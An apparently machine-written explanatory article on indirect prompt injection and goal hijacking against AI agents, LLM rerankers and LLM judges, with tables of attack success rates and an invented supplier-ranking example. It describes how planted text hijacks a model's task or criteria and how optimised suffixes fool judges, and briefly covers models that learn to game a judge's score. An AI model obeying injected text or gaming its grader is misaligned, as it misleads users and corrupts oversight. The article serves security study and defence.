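# Goal hijacking of AI agents through injected text: manipulated rankings, recommendations and evaluations

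## How text in a document can redirect an AI agent

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model. The attacker places text in the model's input so that the model follows the attacker instead of the user or developer. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the system. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text in something the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a résumé, and may never use the system.

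The indirect form is a particular problem for AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over several steps, fetching documents, using other software and choosing what to do next. Many agents evaluate things, such as by ranking search results, sorting job applications, scoring scientific papers or recommending products. They do this by reading text from people who want a favourable result. Goal hijacking replaces or distorts the agent's objective, such as finding the best offer for a buyer, so that the agent works towards someone else's goal.

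### One sequence of tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, it computes a probability for every token that might come next, P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). The software around the model picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only this sequence to work from. The software therefore starts the sequence with the developer's standing instructions, then adds the user's request and any documents the job requires.

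The formula does not include who wrote each token. Developers put markers between the parts of the input and train models to give some parts more weight than others. But the markers are also tokens, and the weighting is learned and can fail.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programs give commands to databases in a language called SQL, and the attacker types a fragment of a command into, for example, the username box of a website. A carelessly written program pastes the fragment into its own command, and the database carries it out. Programmers have for years been able to prevent this by sending the command and the username separately, so that the database never treats the username as a command. In September 2022, the programmer Simon Willison wished for a similar fix for language models, an interface that would take the instruction and the data as two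 separate inputs (Willison, 2022, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*). A reader pointed out that one version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, already had two separate inputs, and that injection through the data input still worked. By April 2023, Willison had added a note that the idea was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to carry out on the models available at the time.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has since taken much the same position. In December 2025, its technical director for platforms research, David C, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that a complete fix is coming. A database handles commands and data differently, but inside a language model there is "only ever 'next token'", so prompt injection may never go away as SQL injection could. David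 C prefers the older idea of a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable", so the people who deploy one can only make the confusion rarer and less harmful.

### Three suppliers

Suppose a school wants 200 stacking chairs and asks an agent to rank three suppliers. The suppliers and their terms are invented.

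| Supplier | Price per chair | Delivery | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | £31 | 3 weeks | 5 years |
| Brill | £34 | 2 weeks | 5 years |
| Corran | £42 | 7 weeks | 2 years |

Ashby or Brill ought to win, depending on how much the school minds waiting an extra week. Corran ought to come last.

The agent's developer has written a standing instruction to compare suppliers on price, delivery and guarantee, and to return a ranked list with reasons. The software puts this first in the sequence and the school's request after it. The model's first output is a call to open the three suppliers' websites. The software fetches the pages, strips out most of the layout and adds the remaining text to the end of the sequence. The pages from Ashby, Brill and Corran all describe chairs, but Corran's also contains, near the bottom, a one-sentence request for AI assistants to put Corran first in any comparison.

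The model now has to continue a sequence that contains two requests about the ranking, one from the school's side and one from Corran, both in ordinary English. A human buyer would see at once where the second came from. The model may do the equivalent by treating that request as a fact about Corran's page, ranking Corran last and perhaps warning the school. If it complies instead, it will probably also give reasons, because the developer asked for them, and those reasons have to fit a list that already has Corran at the top. The school then receives a neat comparison that presents a seven-week wait as a sign of careful workmanship. The model may also move Corran from last to second, which is harder to spot.

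Corran wrote a sentence on its own website, without breaking into any system, and the agent of every buyer who looks there will read it. The sentence might be worth writing even if it worked on only one agent in twenty.

The damage can go further if the agent does more than write a list. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that web agents choose tools and make decisions based on what they read, so a malicious page can steer an agent's actions as well as its answers. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker can do anything that direct access to the agent's tools would allow. An agent that only ranks items may have very few tools, but the attacker's goal here is to manipulate the ranking.

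### From a translation trick to a listed risk

In one of the first warnings about prompt injection, the AI security company Preamble privately reported the weakness to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. OpenAI acknowledged the message within half an hour, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Preamble had found the problem in classification, where the model assigns a text to a category, so the weakness appeared in a judging task from the start. Preamble made the exchange public on 22 September, after others had found the same weakness.

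Riley Goodside had posted examples on Twitter eleven days earlier. He asked GPT-3 to translate a text into French, but the text was an order to drop the translation and write a taunt. GPT-3 wrote the taunt. It did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks and that the model must not listen to them. Willison wrote up the examples the next day and proposed the name "prompt injection". Within the week, users attacked a recruitment start-up's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to answer any tweet about remote work. They made it print nonsense and threats and disclose its instructions, which told it to be positive about remote work.

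The phrase "goal hijacking" comes from *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022), a workshop paper from that November, which separated two aims an attacker might have. In prompt leaking, the attacker wants the application's hidden instructions. In goal hijacking, the attacker wants the model to abandon its job and print a phrase of the attacker's choosing. Later writers broadened the second definition. In the *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023), goal hijacking covers any attempt to redirect a model from its original objective to one the attacker prefers, which is roughly how people use the term now. The *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) treats goal hijacking and prompt leaking as the two forms of prompt injection, and an attacker can deliver either of them directly or indirectly. The same survey separates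 prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user disguises a forbidden request as an innocent one to get round a model's safety rules. Corran's sentence is not a jailbreak, because safety rules don't forbid ranking a chair supplier first, and a model that refuses every harmful request might still do it.

Up to this point, the attacker was nearly always the user, and the victim was the developer or nobody. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when the attacker is a third party and the user is innocent. They introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, when companies were hurrying to connect language models to search engines, email and office software. They argued that once a model retrieves documents for itself, the line between data and instructions blurs, and handling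 a retrieved page becomes comparable to running a stranger's program. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, and on their own test applications.

Much of Greshake and colleagues' paper concerns stolen data and self-spreading messages, but a shorter passage on manipulated content is the part relevant to evaluating agents. They warned that a planted instruction could make a search assistant summarise a document wrongly, leave out particular sources or include undisclosed advertising. They also observed that an attacker had only to state the goal, because the model might work out some of the means itself, such as searching for support for the planted claim and choosing which sources to show. They described the model as a "vulnerable, easy-to-manipulate, intermediate layer between users and information", and thought users would struggle to notice the manipulation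 because the answers sound confident and people tend to assume that a search tool is impartial.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes ranked lists of security risks that many companies use as a checklist. Its December 2025 list for AI agents, developed with more than 100 experts and practitioners, ranks "Agent Goal Hijack" first (OWASP, 2025). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let attackers use hidden text in an email to steal confidential data, which is a more dramatic harm than a manipulated purchase.

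The new edition of OWASP's separate list for language-model applications, published in August 2026, again puts prompt injection first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) noted that practitioners ranked it first for the third year running, although relatively few recorded incidents involve it. Perhaps few attacks succeed, or perhaps incident records are poor at catching this kind of harm. A company that loses confidential files may find out, whereas a school that receives a list with Corran at the top has no particular reason to report anything. The number of incidents alone does not show which explanation is right. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the list, advised designers to assume that an AI system "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and to put enforceable controls around it.

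### Task, criteria and evidence

An attacker who wants to move Corran up the ranking can target different parts of the agent's work. The crudest attack replaces the task. Corran's page might tell the agent to stop comparing suppliers and do some other job whose result is the word "Corran". The agent then no longer evaluates anything, so the prices on Ashby's page don't affect the result.

Corran can instead leave the task unchanged and try to change the criteria the agent uses to judge. Corran offers forty colours, so it might tell the agent on its page that the number of available colours matters more than anything else in school furniture. The agent still reads all three pages, compares them and gives reasons, but it applies the wrong standard. Somebody who skims the result would find it well argued.

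*The Ranking Blind Spot* (Qian, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two attacks on language models that rank search results. In "decision objective hijacking", injected text replaces the task of judging relevance with a different, simpler one. In "decision criteria hijacking", the model still judges relevance, but the injected text redefines what counts as relevant. Qian and colleagues attribute both attacks to the model's potential failure to separate a document's content from instructions inserted into it, and to keep to its original criteria when it meets a conflicting instruction. Replacing the task works best when the attacker knows how the ranking system words its question and what form of answer it expects. Redefining relevance requires no such knowledge and transfers between ranking methods, so Qian and colleagues consider it the more practical threat.

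Text in a document can also distort the agent's evidence. For example, Corran's page could falsely state that delivery takes one week. The agent would keep the school's task and criteria but still get the answer wrong because it relied on that claim.

### Orders, planted evidence and persuasion

Instruction injection is text that tells the model what to do or conclude, such as Corran's original sentence or the line about colours. Data injection instead supplies false or hidden evidence in an item's favour, such as the one-week delivery time or a block of glowing testimonials that the software reads in the page's code but human visitors never see.

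Instructions and planted evidence can each be used against more than one of the three targets. An instruction can target the evidence, for instance by telling the agent to disregard bad reviews of Corran. Planted evidence can also change the criteria. A fake report claiming that, under a new industry standard, colour range predicts how long chairs last would push the agent towards Corran's preferred measure, even though the report contains no instructions.

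The two call for different defences. An instruction is out of place in a supplier's page, so one can at least imagine a model that never obeys an instruction it finds there. Such a model would be immune to Corran's original sentence, but it would still accept the one-week delivery time, because the school asked it to take facts from suppliers' pages. These pages are untrusted data, meaning text that the agent must read although its author has no authority to instruct the agent. The supplier is still entitled to provide information, and data injection abuses that right. To resist it, an agent would need some way to find out that the claim is false.

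Both kinds of injection differ from honest persuasion. Ashby may advertise in large type that its chairs are cheap and carry a long guarantee, and say nothing about an ugly range of colours, because buyers expect sellers to present their products favourably. Ashby may even argue openly that a school should care more about guarantees than about delivery times. The reader can weigh and reject that attempt to influence the criteria, whereas Corran's line about colours is a command disguised as part of the agent's brief.

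Two questions usually separate advertising from manipulation: whether the claim is true, and whether the author would be content for the human buyer to read the same text as the agent. If both answers are yes, the page is advertising, even if its author wrote it with AI agents in mind. A page is harder to classify if it is truthful but a company has repeatedly rewritten it until language models favour it for reasons unrelated to the product. People will disagree about whether that is marketing or manipulation. Exaggeration raises the same difficulty, as it did long before AI agents existed.

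### Measuring an attack

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model's output changed as the attacker wanted. In an early example, Perez and Ribeiro took 35 prompts for ordinary applications, such as correcting grammar, from OpenAI's page of examples, inserted hostile text into each and counted how often GPT-3 printed the attacker's phrase. With their best settings, they reached 58.6% on text-davinci-002, the most capable version they tested. On text-ada-001, the least capable, the rate was 13.8%. The rate also depended on the phrase, at 70.0% for a harmless one and 49.3% for a call to kill all humans. These models are obsolete and the numbers don't apply to today's, but the differences show that a success rate describes a particular combination of attack, model, task and desired output, not the model alone.

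In that experiment any success was plainly due to the attack, since a grammar corrector would not otherwise print a call to kill all humans. In a ranking, though, the attacker's item might have won anyway. Suppose a tester runs the school's comparison 100 times with an injected sentence on Ashby's page, and Ashby comes first 65 times. Ashby has the lowest price and a five-year guarantee, so it might come first 60 times out of 100 without the sentence. In that case the sentence accounts for only about five wins, which could be chance, and a reported success rate of 65% would greatly overstate the attack's effect. The same 65 wins for Corran, which hardly ever comes first on its merits, would be much more worrying, because the sentence would account for nearly all of them.

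The baseline is the attacker's success rate on the same task with no injected text. If p₀ is the baseline and p₁ is the success rate with the injection, the effect of the injection is p₁ − p₀. When the baseline is high, it also helps to calculate (p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀). This is the share of otherwise lost trials that the injection turned into wins, provided it never spoiled a trial the attacker would have won. Under that condition, an attack that raises Ashby from 60% to 90% adds 30 percentage points and turns three quarters of the trials Ashby would have lost into wins.

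Researchers account for the baseline in different ways. *Vocabulary Attack to Hijack Large Language Model Applications* (2024) first checked whether the model would produce the target output without any manipulation, since success in such a case would not be evidence that the attack works. Qian and colleagues had each model rank the documents without an attack, then attacked low-ranked passages and recorded how far they rose. Choosing low-ranked passages pushes the baseline towards zero, but it may not reach zero. Language models can give different answers to the same question on different runs, and rankers of this kind are known to favour items for their position in the list. Some low-ranked passages would therefore rank well on a second run, or in a different order, without an attack. The safest comparison is to run the clean version as many times as the attacked one, with the same documents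 in the same order.

Laboratory tests usually measure how often an injection succeeds once the model has read it. On the open web, the agent must first find the page, and Greshake and colleagues noted that attackers could use ordinary search-engine optimisation to make this more likely. The overall success rate is the chance that an agent reads the page multiplied by the chance that the injected text then works. If Corran's page reaches one buyer's agent in ten, and its sentence works on half of the agents that read it, Corran gains about one ranking in twenty.

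## Models that rank search results

Search engines commonly rank documents in two stages. A fast method searches the whole collection and returns perhaps a hundred candidates, then a slower, more accurate model, called the reranker, orders them. The fast method is often BM25, a formula that counts the query's words in each document, giving rare words more weight and penalizing long documents. If a document contains a sentence addressed to the ranking system, BM25 treats it like any other text, but a language model used as the reranker may act on it.

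### Ways of comparing documents

Pairwise ranking is one of several ways to get a ranking from a language model. The software gives the model the query and two documents, labelled A and B, and asks for the letter of the more relevant one. It repeats this for other pairs and builds the ranking from the answers. This method is precise but requires many comparisons. 100 documents make 4,950 pairs, or 9,900 comparisons if the software tries each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for one position.

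In setwise ranking, the model receives the query and a small set of documents, four in the experiments below, and picks the most relevant one. A sorting algorithm keeps choosing sets until it has the top of the ranking. *Every Clause Counts* (2026) notes that this takes fewer calls to the model than pairwise ranking. In listwise ranking, the model receives the query and a longer list of documents and writes all their labels in order of relevance, such as C, A, D, B. The software can't use the answer if the model departs from the expected format, and some models often do.

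In pointwise ranking, the model scores each document on its own, without comparing it to others. The score often comes from the probability the model gives to a particular answer, and many commercial services don't disclose these probabilities.

When a model compares documents, it receives the competing documents in the same input. If the school from the earlier example searches for stacking chairs, Corran's page may appear directly beside Ashby's, and a sentence on Corran's page can change how the model treats both.

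### Hijacking the objective or the criteria

Qian and colleagues published a study of objective and criteria hijacking in November 2025. Objective hijacking gave the model a trivial task whose only correct answer was the attacker's passage. Criteria hijacking redefined "relevant" so that the attacker's passage qualified regardless of its topic.

They tested both on passages from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks of TREC, a series of search evaluations in which human assessors grade how well passages answer a query. They added the injected text to a passage that had lost without it, and counted the attempt as a success if that passage then came first.

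Under the criteria attack, GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, changed its choice in all 4,096 pairs from the 2019 data. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, did so in 27% of them. The objective attack worked best on pairs, where a single letter decides the outcome, and the criteria attack usually worked better on lists. Qian and colleagues concluded that stronger models are more vulnerable, apparently because they follow instructions better, including injected ones.

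A smaller test in the same paper's appendix gave the opposite result, with the larger model affected less. For each of ten queries, the researchers took Google's top ten web pages and added the injected text to the page the model had ranked last. They then tried eleven wordings of the ranking question. Depending on the wording, the page moved up by an average of 2.1 to 4.7 places with Meta's Llama-3-8B, and by 0.8 to 2.3 with the much larger Llama-3-70B. Ten queries are very few, but this test was the more realistic of the two because it used whole web pages instead of short passages.

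### The replication

*The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) repeated the experiments and extended them to more models, other subjects and the quality of a full ranking. The researchers, from the University of Queensland and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, ran 4,096 instances for every combination of model, ranking method, attack and dataset. Each instance had two passages for pairwise ranking or four for setwise and listwise ranking. The attacked passage was again one that the model had not chosen in the clean run.

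The table gives their percentage success rates on the 2019 data when the injected text is at the end of the passage. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns during training.

| Model | Pairwise, objective | Pairwise, criteria | Setwise, objective | Setwise, criteria | Listwise, criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 100 | 75 | 76 | 37 | 2 |
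| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 3 | 73 | 71 | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 8 | 87 | 84 | 38 |
| Qwen3-14B | 90 | 98 | 89 | 97 | 97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96 | 95 | 90 | 96 | 97 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 16 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61 | 38 | 56 | 39 | 30 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 92 | 94 | 89 | 92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99 | 71 | 95 | 91 | 99 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
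| Flan-T5-Large (0.8B) | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 | no valid output |
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | no valid output |

The table leaves out the objective attack on lists. The original version of that attack had an error that made many answers unusable. Yin and colleagues corrected the error after consulting the original researchers, but the new wording no longer matched the other tests, so they dropped the attack from most of their analysis.

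On pairs and sets, success rates in the second study differed from those in the first by less than six percentage points on average, but the gaps were much wider for two small models. For one of them, Qwen3-8B, the criteria attack's success rate on sets rose from 62% to 84%, while its rate on pairs fell from 27% to 8%. Yin and colleagues suspect that small differences in the computing environment, such as the version of the software that ran the models, caused the gaps. A single rate for a small model may therefore be off by about twenty points, even when it is based on thousands of trials.

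The replication also supported some results with more data. Both studies calculate success rates from valid answers only. In the original study, the criteria attack on lists succeeded in 98% of 293 valid answers from Google's Gemma-3-27B. In the replication, it succeeded in 99% of 4,077 valid answers from the same model.

These rates are for a single comparison, and a full ranking takes many. If a passage must win four sets in a row to reach the top, and has an independent 90% chance in each, it gets there about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The drop is small for a model with a rate near 100%, but at 40% the passage would reach the top less than 3% of the time.

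### Position, length and subject

Injected text worked at either end of a passage, but sometimes worked better at the end. When models compared pairs of passages, position seldom made much difference. The exception was Qwen3-32B, where the criteria attack had a success rate of 95% with the text at the end and 58% with it at the beginning. When models compared sets of passages, placing the text at the end raised the success rate by roughly 20 percentage points for most Qwen3 models under the criteria attack, and by 10 to 20 points for Gemma-3 under the objective attack. Qian and colleagues had described the weakness as independent of position, based on a few tests, but that now looks roughly true for pairs and untrue for sets.

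To test whether the subject matters, Yin and colleagues repeated the attacks on collections about biomedicine, argument, fact checking and named entities. Across models, the average attack success rate on general web passages correlated strongly (0.97) with the average on these specialised collections, though every model's rate was slightly lower on the latter. How easily a ranker can be manipulated therefore seems to depend mostly on the model.

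Shorter documents were generally easier to attack. Attacks succeeded most often on DBpedia, a collection of entity descriptions that average about 50 words. Success rates were lower on Touché-2020, whose arguments average 292 words, than on TREC-COVID, whose documents average 161. Longer documents may dilute the influence of injected text because it makes up a smaller share of them. But SciFact, whose documents average 214 words, had lower rates than the longer Touché-2020. Yin and colleagues attribute this to SciFact's two-level relevance grades, which change how the test groups documents. The study did not include attacks on lengthened versions of the same documents, so dilution remains a reasonable guess.

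### Size

Larger models were usually more vulnerable, but the trend was uneven. In the Gemma-3 family, attack success rates rose steeply from 1B to 12B and then levelled off or moved in both directions. The smallest Qwen3 model, at 0.6B, was an exception. The objective attack on pairs succeeded against it in 99.9% of cases, more often than against any larger Qwen3 model. The criteria attack succeeded against it in 75% of cases, compared with only 3% for the 1.7B model. The 1.7B model was not resistant in general, since the objective attack succeeded against it almost every time.

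Some of the low attack success rates among the smallest models reflect incompetence. Gemma-3-1B looks safe in the table, but it often failed to give a valid answer, and without any attack it ranked documents far worse than BM25 did. A model that can't follow the ranking instruction won't reliably follow an injected one either, which may explain part of the apparent link between size and vulnerability.

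Results from other tasks cast doubt on any general rule about how a model's size or capability affects its vulnerability. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (November 2026), a study of models that read technical documents and write compliance records, found average attack success rates of 84% to 90% for three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 56% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 11% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. On agent tasks, *INFUSE* (2026) found no consistent gain in resistance from newer or more capable models. Attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26% of runs, the newer GPT-5.4 in 13% and the small GPT-5-Nano in 8%. *Ranked by Position* (2026) studied an attack on listwise recommenders that adds no text and only changes the order of the candidates. It also found no steady improvement with model size.

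A possible explanation for most of these results is that larger models are better at following any instruction they find, while recognising text they shouldn't take instructions from may depend more on how the developer trained them. If so, size alone would make models more vulnerable up to a point, and training could reverse the effect. The ranking experiments can't confirm this because they include no model at Claude Sonnet 5's level.

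### Why Flan-T5 resisted

The attacks succeeded in only about 3% of cases against the two Flan-T5 models, which Google released in 2022. This figure is averaged over pairs and sets, both attacks and both positions. The Flan-T5 models are the only encoder-decoders in the table. Their encoder reads the whole input in both directions, and a separate decoder then writes the answer. Most current language models are decoder-only and process each token using only the tokens before it.

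These models can rank, unlike Gemma-3-1B. With no attack, Flan-T5-XL ranked as well as LLaMA-3.1-8B, which is more than twice its size. Yin and colleagues suggest that reading in both directions reduces the weight of whatever comes last in the input, and that Flan-T5's early training on filling gaps in text may have trained it to detect material that doesn't fit. They did not test either idea.

The listwise results don't support the claim, because Flan-T5 never produced a valid ordered list, with or without an attack. The zeros reported for it mean only that there was nothing to count. This failure also suggests that Flan-T5 may resist unusual instructions because it is poor at following them, including a request for a ranked list. An obvious next step would be to repeat the attacks using listwise prompts that other researchers have written to suit T5 models.

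Earlier work shows that an encoder-decoder can still be fooled. In *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2024) attacked monoT5, a reranker built on the same T5 design, by inserting single words into passages. Many of these words came from the template used to format the model's input. The most effective template word raised passages by an average of 64 places among 1,000 in one size of the model, while BM25 was not vulnerable to it. Some neutral control words worked about as well, so monoT5 was clearly not following instructions. Flan-T5's low rates are evidence about injected instructions but provide little evidence about other kinds of manipulated text.

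A mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model for each token, did not offer the same protection. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has this design, averaged 85%, and the ordinary Qwen3-32B averaged 84%.

### A few components that choose

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of four families of open models (Llama-3, Qwen-3, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3) on a task close to setwise ranking. The model read a query and four web documents and named the best source. In the attacked version, one document ended with an instruction to favour that document.

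The researchers reran the cases where the instruction had changed the answer, each time replacing one component's output with its value from the clean run. Most replacements made almost no difference. A few largely restored the original choice, and nearly all of these involved attention heads in the model's middle layers. Attention heads carry information from one token to another. These particular heads copy the label of whichever option they attend to, and the manipulated text changes which option that is.

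The clearest measurement comes from a parallel test on factual questions, which used persuasive but false passages instead of instructions. In Llama-3, restoring the full output of the main attention head raised the probability of the right answer by 47 percentage points, and restoring only where the head attended raised it by 42. So the manipulation mostly changed which option the head copied from and left what it copies largely intact.

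This would help explain why such short text can outweigh a whole document of better evidence, and why the model shows no sign of gradually losing confidence. It also suggests that these heads are hard to correct without affecting other choices. When Sun and colleagues trained a small correction to them, the models chose the injected source 29 to 47 percentage points less often, but between 18% and 32% of their choices on clean documents also changed. The study covers only multiple-choice answers, so its findings may not apply to a model that writes out a full ranking with reasons.

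### From single comparisons to a full ranking

An attack can succeed often and still do little harm. If it lifts one useless page above another, the searcher loses nothing. To measure the harm, researchers compare the whole ranking with the human grades, usually using a score called nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results).

Let gᵢ be the gain of the document at rank i, a number that is higher for more relevant documents and zero for irrelevant ones. Add up the gains of the first ten, dividing each by a discount that grows with rank:

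DCG@10 = g₁/log₂2 + g₂/log₂3 + … + g₁₀/log₂11

nDCG@10 is a ranking's DCG@10 divided by the DCG@10 of the best possible order of the same documents. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 if no relevant document appears in the first ten.

Suppose only one page is relevant to the school's search, with a gain of 1. At rank 1 it contributes 1/log₂2 = 1, which is also the best possible total, so nDCG@10 is 1. If three irrelevant pages with injected text move above it, it drops to rank 4 and the score falls to 1/log₂5 ≈ 0.43. If ten such pages move above it, it falls out of the top ten and the score is 0.

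For this part of the study, Yin and colleagues used BM25 to find candidates for each query, and the language model reranked the top 100 setwise. They then added injected text to every candidate that the human assessors had graded irrelevant. They chose setwise ranking partly because it had been the most susceptible. The table shows nDCG@10 on the 2019 data for some of the fifteen models. The last column averages the scores for both attacks at both positions.

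| Ranker | No attack | Objective, text at end | Criteria, text at end | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | 0.51 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
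| Flan-T5-XL | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Reranking BM25 keyword search results with LLaMA-3.3-70B improved the score by 0.22 without an attack but lowered it by 0.43 under the worst attack. Excluding the two Flan-T5 models and Gemma-3-1B, the reranked list was worse than the original BM25 list in 47 of 48 combinations of twelve models and four attack settings.

The position of the injected text mattered more here than in single comparisons. For 14 of the 15 models, text at the end of the document reduced ranking quality significantly more, by about 0.11 on average. The loss also depended on the collection. Attacks succeeded most often on DBpedia, but rankings there lost less quality than those on the TREC data.

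Larger models generally lost more, but this can reflect their higher starting scores. Qwen3-32B lost 0.47 on average and Qwen3-0.6B lost 0.30, but they finished at nearly the same score, 0.24 and 0.25, so almost the whole difference comes from the larger model's better start. Starting scores do not fully explain the difference in Gemma-3, where the 27B model lost more than the 4B model and also finished well below it.

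### One dishonest author

The fall from 0.73 to 0.07 occurs when the owners of all the irrelevant pages cheat at once and the owners of all the relevant pages are honest. An attacker would need to know which pages the assessors consider irrelevant and be able to edit them all. Yin and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic. The figure is useful as a lower limit on how bad the ranking can get, but it doesn't measure what Corran would gain, because dozens of pages containing the same demand can't all come first.

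A second paper from the same group, *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), comes much closer to that situation. The researchers altered one product description at a time in an Amazon product-search collection, rebuilt the search index and ran the whole process. The system retrieved ten products, reranked them listwise and passed the top five to a model that recommended three. Qwen3-8B did both the reranking and the recommending. The target was a product that the reranker had placed tenth, so the recommending model would not have seen it without the attack.

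When retrieval was frozen, so that the altered product was always among the ten, a fixed criteria-hijacking instruction raised it from tenth to about fourth, and it appeared among the three recommendations 44% of the time. When the product also had to get through retrieval, that rate fell to about 15%. Roughly 40% of the altered descriptions never reached the reranker, because the added text weakened their match with the query in the first stage, which is simpler and can't follow instructions.

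A rate of 15% may still be attractive to a seller who can add one sentence for free. Other attacks in the same study, which used a second language model to write text for each product, reached rates between 40% and 54%. The experiment used a single model known to be vulnerable, and the product descriptions lacked the ratings and sales records a shop would normally have, so the rates could be quite different elsewhere.

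### Single documents and newer models

Injected text can still manipulate a model that scores documents separately, although this method keeps an attacker's text away from competing documents. *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (Vo, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models that labeled passages one at a time, a task close to pointwise ranking. An injected English instruction raised the share of passages that GPT-OSS-20B rated too highly from 22% to 69%, and the share for Qwen3-32B from 26% to 54%. Inserting the words of the query without any instruction raised those shares to 27% and 38%. *Illusions of Relevance*, by Tamber and Lin, likewise found that query terms placed in arbitrary passages could mislead rerankers and relevance judges, and a filter for instructions would not catch those terms.

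The models in the two main ranking studies date from 2025 or earlier. No published test seems to have run the leading models of late 2026 through the same pairwise, setwise and listwise comparisons, so the near-100% rates may not apply to them. The closest evidence comes from a July study of ranked recommendations. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (Caville, Kayser and colleagues, 2026) found that commands generally worked less well on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 than plain claims about an item's rank. Even if the newest models resist, a company that reranks thousands of documents for every few queries has good reason to use a small, cheap model.

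## Models that grade the answers of other AI systems

To evaluate a new model, a developer needs someone to read thousands of its answers. People are slow and expensive, so developers often use a second model, called an LLM judge. The judge may give a single answer a score, say from 1 to 10, or choose the better of two answers, as a pairwise ranker does with documents.

On a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models, the judge's grades determine a model's place on the leaderboard. In best-of-N selection, a system writes N answers to the same question and the user sees only the one the judge picks. In reinforcement learning, the grade is the reward. The model in training writes answers, the judge scores them, and each training step makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) also lists judges that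 filter data and monitor the actions of agents.

A company that submits a model to a leaderboard has an obvious reason to cheat, but graded answers are untrusted data even when everyone involved is honest. The reason lies in training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

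The bias term covers whatever the judge rewards apart from quality, such as length, flattery or an answer's claims about its own correctness. Training raises the total score, whether the increase comes from quality or bias. If a closing sentence saying that the answer is correct earns an extra half point, the model will learn to write more such sentences, even though no person thought of the trick. Researchers call this reward hacking.

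### The first attacks on judges

In March 2024, Shi, Yuan and colleagues attacked two small open models acting as judges, Mistral-7B and Openchat-3.5, in *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took 20 questions from two benchmarks, chose an answer to each that ought to lose, and collected 50 rival answers from various other models. A program then searched for text to attach to the losing answer, using the judge's internal calculations to see which changes helped that answer win.

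With this optimised text attached, the judges picked the bad answer in 88% to 93% of comparisons. A handwritten sentence praising the answer worked in only about 10% of comparisons with Openchat and 20% with Mistral, and much of that success depended on the order of the answers. In one test, the handwritten sentence succeeded 18.8% of the time, but the judge chose the praised answer in both orders in only 0.2% of cases. The optimised text succeeded in both orders in 79% to 87% of cases.

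The attacker needed the judge's weights and had to search for new text for each question. The text also worked less well when it faced more rival answers than it had been fitted to. On one question, text fitted to sets of four answers won 98% of the time with sets of four and 79% with sets of five. In the final version of the paper, Shi and colleagues extended the attack to search, training feedback and an agent's choice of tools. They also tested several ways to detect the text, including a check for improbable strings of words, and found them all insufficient.

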